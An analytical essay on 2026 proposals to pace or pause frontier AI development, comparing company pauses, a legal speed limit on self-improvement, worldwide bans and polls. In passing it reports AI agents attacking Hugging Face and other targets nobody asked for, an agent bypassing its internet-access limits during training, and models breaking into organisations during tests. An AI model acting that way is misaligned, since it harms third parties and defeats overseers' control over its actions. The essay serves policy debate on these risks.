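In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks companies to start slowing down. They would keep training models but take the time to make them safe. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, with nearly the same access as employees, to check that it had done so. Amodei also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments to seek an agreement that includes authoritarian states.

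Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are much better subjects, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include a "speed limit" on self-improvement. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* reports that Amodei has in mind a period of 60 to 90 days in which advanced models could not improve their own abilities autonomously.

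| Proposal | What it asks for | Who should act | How long | When work can resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | A ban on advanced AI, its infrastructure and research into algorithms | All nations | Indefinitely | Perhaps when much more intelligent people can manage it |
| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | A ban on developing superintelligence | Not stated | Until it meets both conditions | When scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it |
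| "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026) | Tools for slowing AI later | The US government, with others | No slowdown yet | Does not apply |
| Amodei (September 2026) | Slower progress, with outside evaluators | Companies, then governments | Perhaps a year or two gained | Work never stops |
| Amodei (November 2026) | A wait before a new model helps build the next | The US Congress | 60–90 days for each model | When the wait ends, unless an agency extends it |

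The ban and the Statement rest on predictions about machines nobody has built. The employees' letter is also mainly about the future, since it warns that automated research could produce results faster than people can understand or control them.

Amodei gives two reasons. He says AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it helps to build its successors. He also cites a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He admits that the attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but it worries him because he thinks a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the internet within six to twelve months. Someone persuaded by Thorstad could accept this as a reason for better security and outside evaluators, which would be useful even without an intelligence explosion,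 and still reject a worldwide ban.

The proposals also differ in what they would slow. In June Amodei had proposed a law on testing the most capable models. Alex Amadori of ControlAI, a campaign group, objected that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not just its deployment. Musk takes nearly the opposite view. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports him saying that research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Amadori has the better argument if the main danger is self-improvement, because a company can use a model it never releases to build the next one. The July attack also came from a test inside a company, so withholding a product would not have prevented it.

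### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI mostly paused in response to incidents. After the July attack, it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, an agent bypassed the limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would suspend other training of its most capable models, along with tests and other work in which they used tools, until it had better safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for October, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

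Anthropic had its own incidents, in which its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests. In August it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training exercises for several weeks.

In November, Anthropic announced a delay that no incident had prompted. It postponed the main training of its next model from November until at least January, to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well the model's aims match those its developers intend. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Digi24 adds that the company plans to move another 100 employees to work on safety and security.

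Governments had already led companies to suspend or delay models without a new law on the pace of AI. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. OpenAI delayed the full release of another model after officials decided it had similar capabilities.

The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control") notes that both companies kept releasing their most advanced systems despite these pauses, saying that they meant to moderate the pace, not stop. Anthropic released two new frontier models the same month it announced the training delay. Its shares rose 5% on the day of the announcement. Investors don't seem to have expected the delay to cost much, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

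The harm to everyone else depends on whether a delay at one company postpones the benefits of AI. Suppose that it postpones superintelligence by the full six weeks, and that superintelligence would end nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived. About seven million people, or 0.09% of the world's population, would die in those six weeks. On the person-affecting view, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.09 percentage points. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would have to lower the risk by 0.8 to 1.6 points. If the risk is 10%, safety research would need to remove only a modest share of it. If the risk is below 1%, a two-year delay can't lower it enough to be worth it on this view.

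These figures overstate the harm of delay, because cures would take time to reach people and rival companies might build superintelligence on the original date anyway. But if rivals do that, the delay may not make the world much safer either.

### When the leader slows down

Bostrom compares pauses by a leading company, by a government and by international agreement. He finds a pause by the leader relatively attractive because it needs no new bureaucracy and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, though this also means it can't last longer than the lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. Google released four frontier models in about five weeks, between mid-October and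 18 November.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says no single company can risk slowing down alone. In such a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither races than if both do. The invented scores below are for one of two companies.

| | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
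| It slows down | 3 | 1 |
| It races | 4 | 2 |

AI companies' promises to slow down are unreliable because each company gains by breaking its own. In their letter, the employees therefore ask the government for help.

But the race may not be a prisoner's dilemma. If a company that raced ahead would probably lose control of what it built, racing against a slower rival might score only 2. Each company would then want to slow down if it knew its rival was doing so too, and they would need reliable inspections more than penalties. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who signed the letter, seems to agree, since he fears that everyone will lose in a race between countries. How hard it is to agree on a pause therefore depends partly on how dangerous the competitors think AI is.

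Amodei also thinks a leading company can get others to follow its example. He asks recruits who like one of Anthropic's safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. OpenAI quickly matched his promise on outside evaluators. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access to new models at Anthropic since mid-October. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says the companies have not given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect their trade secrets.

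Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers of AI worse, but doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and about to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leading company may gain from a rule that slows everyone equally. This is a good reason to let someone else write the rule, but it doesn't show that slowing down would be a mistake.

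### A speed limit in law

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz complains that this leaves out the most interesting case, a pause that every country joins. The worry about authoritarian states would then largely disappear, and Amodei doesn't say whether he would support such a pause.

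His proposed wait is a narrower measure. According to Freedom Bunker, he compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The earlier example of a self-improvement loop, where the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the last, illustrates the effect. Suppose all work on the next generation stops during the wait.

| Wait between generations | Time for two generations | Time for ten generations |
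|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 24 months |
| 14 days | 18.5 months | 28 months |
| 90 days | 21 months | 51 months |

The 90-day wait makes little difference while generations take many months. By the tenth generation, which would otherwise take about 17 hours, it accounts for almost all of the time. Ord showed that a literal singularity requires the time per generation to approach zero, which a fixed wait prevents. If Thorstad is right, progress would stay slow enough that waiting 90 days would not matter very much. Sceptics about the intelligence explosion have less reason to oppose this limit than any other restriction in the table of proposals.

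In practice the delay would be shorter, because the company could keep using its older models. Anthropic's rule applies only to new models that advance the frontier, and it exempts safety work. A company could try to evade such a rule by describing an important improvement as a minor update, or capabilities research as safety research.

Bostrom warns that a badly designed law can produce "safety theater", in which companies fill in forms but the danger stays the same. Mowshowitz thinks this has already begun. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and kept another for its real decisions. A fixed wait is harder to fake than a safety report, because anyone with access to the company's records can count the days. But Amodei would also let an agency extend the wait, and the agency would then have to judge how safe the model was.

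Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects to giving officials that power. According to Freedom Bunker, he says Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but never about how to restrain regulators. He also expects large companies to use the rules to keep small ones out. A threshold could protect small companies by exempting all but the developers of the most capable models, though Le Pogam thinks even this would let the biggest firms write the rules for the rest.

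Bostrom's most serious warning about national laws is that halting civilian work while exempting the military might make AI research more secretive and more focused on weapons. An embedded evaluator at Anthropic could do nothing about a model in a military laboratory, so a speed limit would have to cover both companies and military laboratories.

A law to pause or slow AI would also have to pass Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Republicans have done little to regulate AI and that Democrats, who take over both houses in January 2027, are more willing to do so. But Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

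### A worldwide ban

An international ban would deal with some problems that a national law creates. If it covered every country and every army, companies could not escape it by moving abroad. Bostrom thinks it could avoid some of the danger of military AI, provided that inspectors could check that everyone was complying.

Bostrom fears that some countries would sign an agreement and then cheat, as the Soviet Union did over biological weapons, or that accusations of cheating would lead to conflict. Advocates reply that advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips, which very few factories can make. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares runs, published a draft treaty that would put all but the smallest clusters of AI chips under international monitoring. This is a strong answer for new chips, but the ones that companies and governments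 already own would be harder to find.

Bostrom also describes a much smaller agreement. If the United States and China were about to build dangerous systems at the same time, both could suspend large training runs for a limited period, while inspectors checked that their biggest AI data centres were idle. The tools requested in the employees' letter would make this possible.

A pause might also lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends, leaving people with no practice using the systems in between. Suppose that countries stop training new models for three years but go on making chips and improving algorithms. If the stock of chips doubles and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a company that resumed training could use 8 × 27, or 216, times as much effective computing power as before. Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed ban would address this by covering chips and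 algorithms as well as training. But research on algorithms is much harder for inspectors to detect than a data centre, so enforcing the ban would require far more control over what scientists do. Bostrom worries that the authority enforcing a ban could become totalitarian.

A temporary ban might also become permanent. Bostrom compares the world to a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates because the water is cold. Whenever the date for launching superintelligence arrived, people might decide to wait a little longer. This could happen even if everyone reasoned well. The people in charge would usually be neither very old nor very ill, so they would have reason to wait, and by the time they grew old, younger people with the same reason would have replaced them.

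The Statement on Superintelligence tries to avoid a permanent ban by setting conditions for lifting it. But those conditions can end the ban only if someone can tell when they have been met. Xerxes, a Google DeepMind researcher who signed the employees' letter, says that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but can't yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. Until they can, a broad consensus on safety is unlikely.

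Yudkowsky and Soares would probably accept that risk, because they think the alternative is almost certain death. By the same rough calculation as before, about 2.5 billion people would die during a 40-year ban if superintelligence would otherwise have prevented those deaths. On the person-affecting view, the ban would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 31 percentage points to be worthwhile. It would meet that threshold for someone who puts the risk at 95% and expects four decades of work to remove most of it. If the risk is only 10%, the ban would lead to more deaths than it could prevent. On the impersonal view, the ban could still be worthwhile at 10%, provided that it ended.

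### Unheeded and premature warnings

Bostrom fears that if calls for a pause are ignored and no catastrophe follows, the public will take later warnings less seriously. The 2023 letter fits this description fairly well. He also thinks a pause that came too early would seem pointless and make people unwilling to try again.

The employees' letter largely avoids both problems, because it asks governments to prepare for a slowdown without claiming that the time for one has come. Mowshowitz makes the same distinction, and argues that if nobody prepares in advance, governments will have to improvise something worse in an emergency. But preparation can also fail politically, because someone who opposes any slowdown may reasonably suspect that a government with the tools to slow AI will eventually use them.

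### Opponents of slowing down

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the most aggressive argument for speed in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023. He claimed that any slowing of AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, called such deaths "a form of murder", and listed the precautionary principle among his enemies. He considered the people who might die because AI came late, but not those who might die because it came too early. Bostrom shares Andreessen's concern about delay, but his calculation often favours a short pause because it includes both groups.

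Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a more moderate case in September 2026, implying that the industry didn't need to slow down together and pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic partly support his view, since both companies stopped work without waiting for their rivals. But OpenAI's pauses mostly came after something had gone wrong, which would be too late if the failure were irreversible.

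Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". But in September Trump signed a voluntary accord under which companies promised internal controls and outside auditors.

His main argument is that if the United States slowed down and China didn't, America could lose its lead and gain no safety. Amodei accepts part of this. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and to protect American models better against theft. He estimates that American companies are seldom more than six to twelve months ahead. A six-week delay would easily fit within that lead, but the extra year or two he hopes for would use it all up unless the restrictions also slowed China.

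But those restrictions give China a reason not to cooperate. Amodei is asking it to join an agreement that would leave it permanently behind, or at least would look that way from Beijing. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". This is close to another of Bostrom's warnings, that campaigning for a pause can intensify competition between countries by drawing attention to the technology's importance.

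A smaller agreement would be easier to reach. The American and Chinese governments decided in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. China has as much reason as America to fear an AI that escapes human control, whoever built it, so the two countries could agree about accidents while still competing to build AI.

### What polls show

In polls, most Americans favour caution, though the size of the majority depends on the question. In April 2023 YouGov told 20,810 adults about the open letter and the "profound risks" it warned of, and asked whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Sixty-nine percent said they would. Later that spring Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked 2,444 Americans a differently worded question about a pause and put support at 51%.

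In a spring 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 adults, 80% chose to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Another 9% chose to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The question mentioned the drawback of slower development, but someone could choose the rules without wanting a pause. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 adults that autumn, a combined 64% said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute was campaigning for a ban at the time.

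None of these questions mentioned that a delay might postpone cures. Pollsters could ask how long people would be willing to wait for safer AI if some of those now ill would die in the meantime. They would also have to poll people outside the United States, because Häggström wants majority support worldwide before anyone launches a superintelligence, and Americans make up only about 4% of the world's population.
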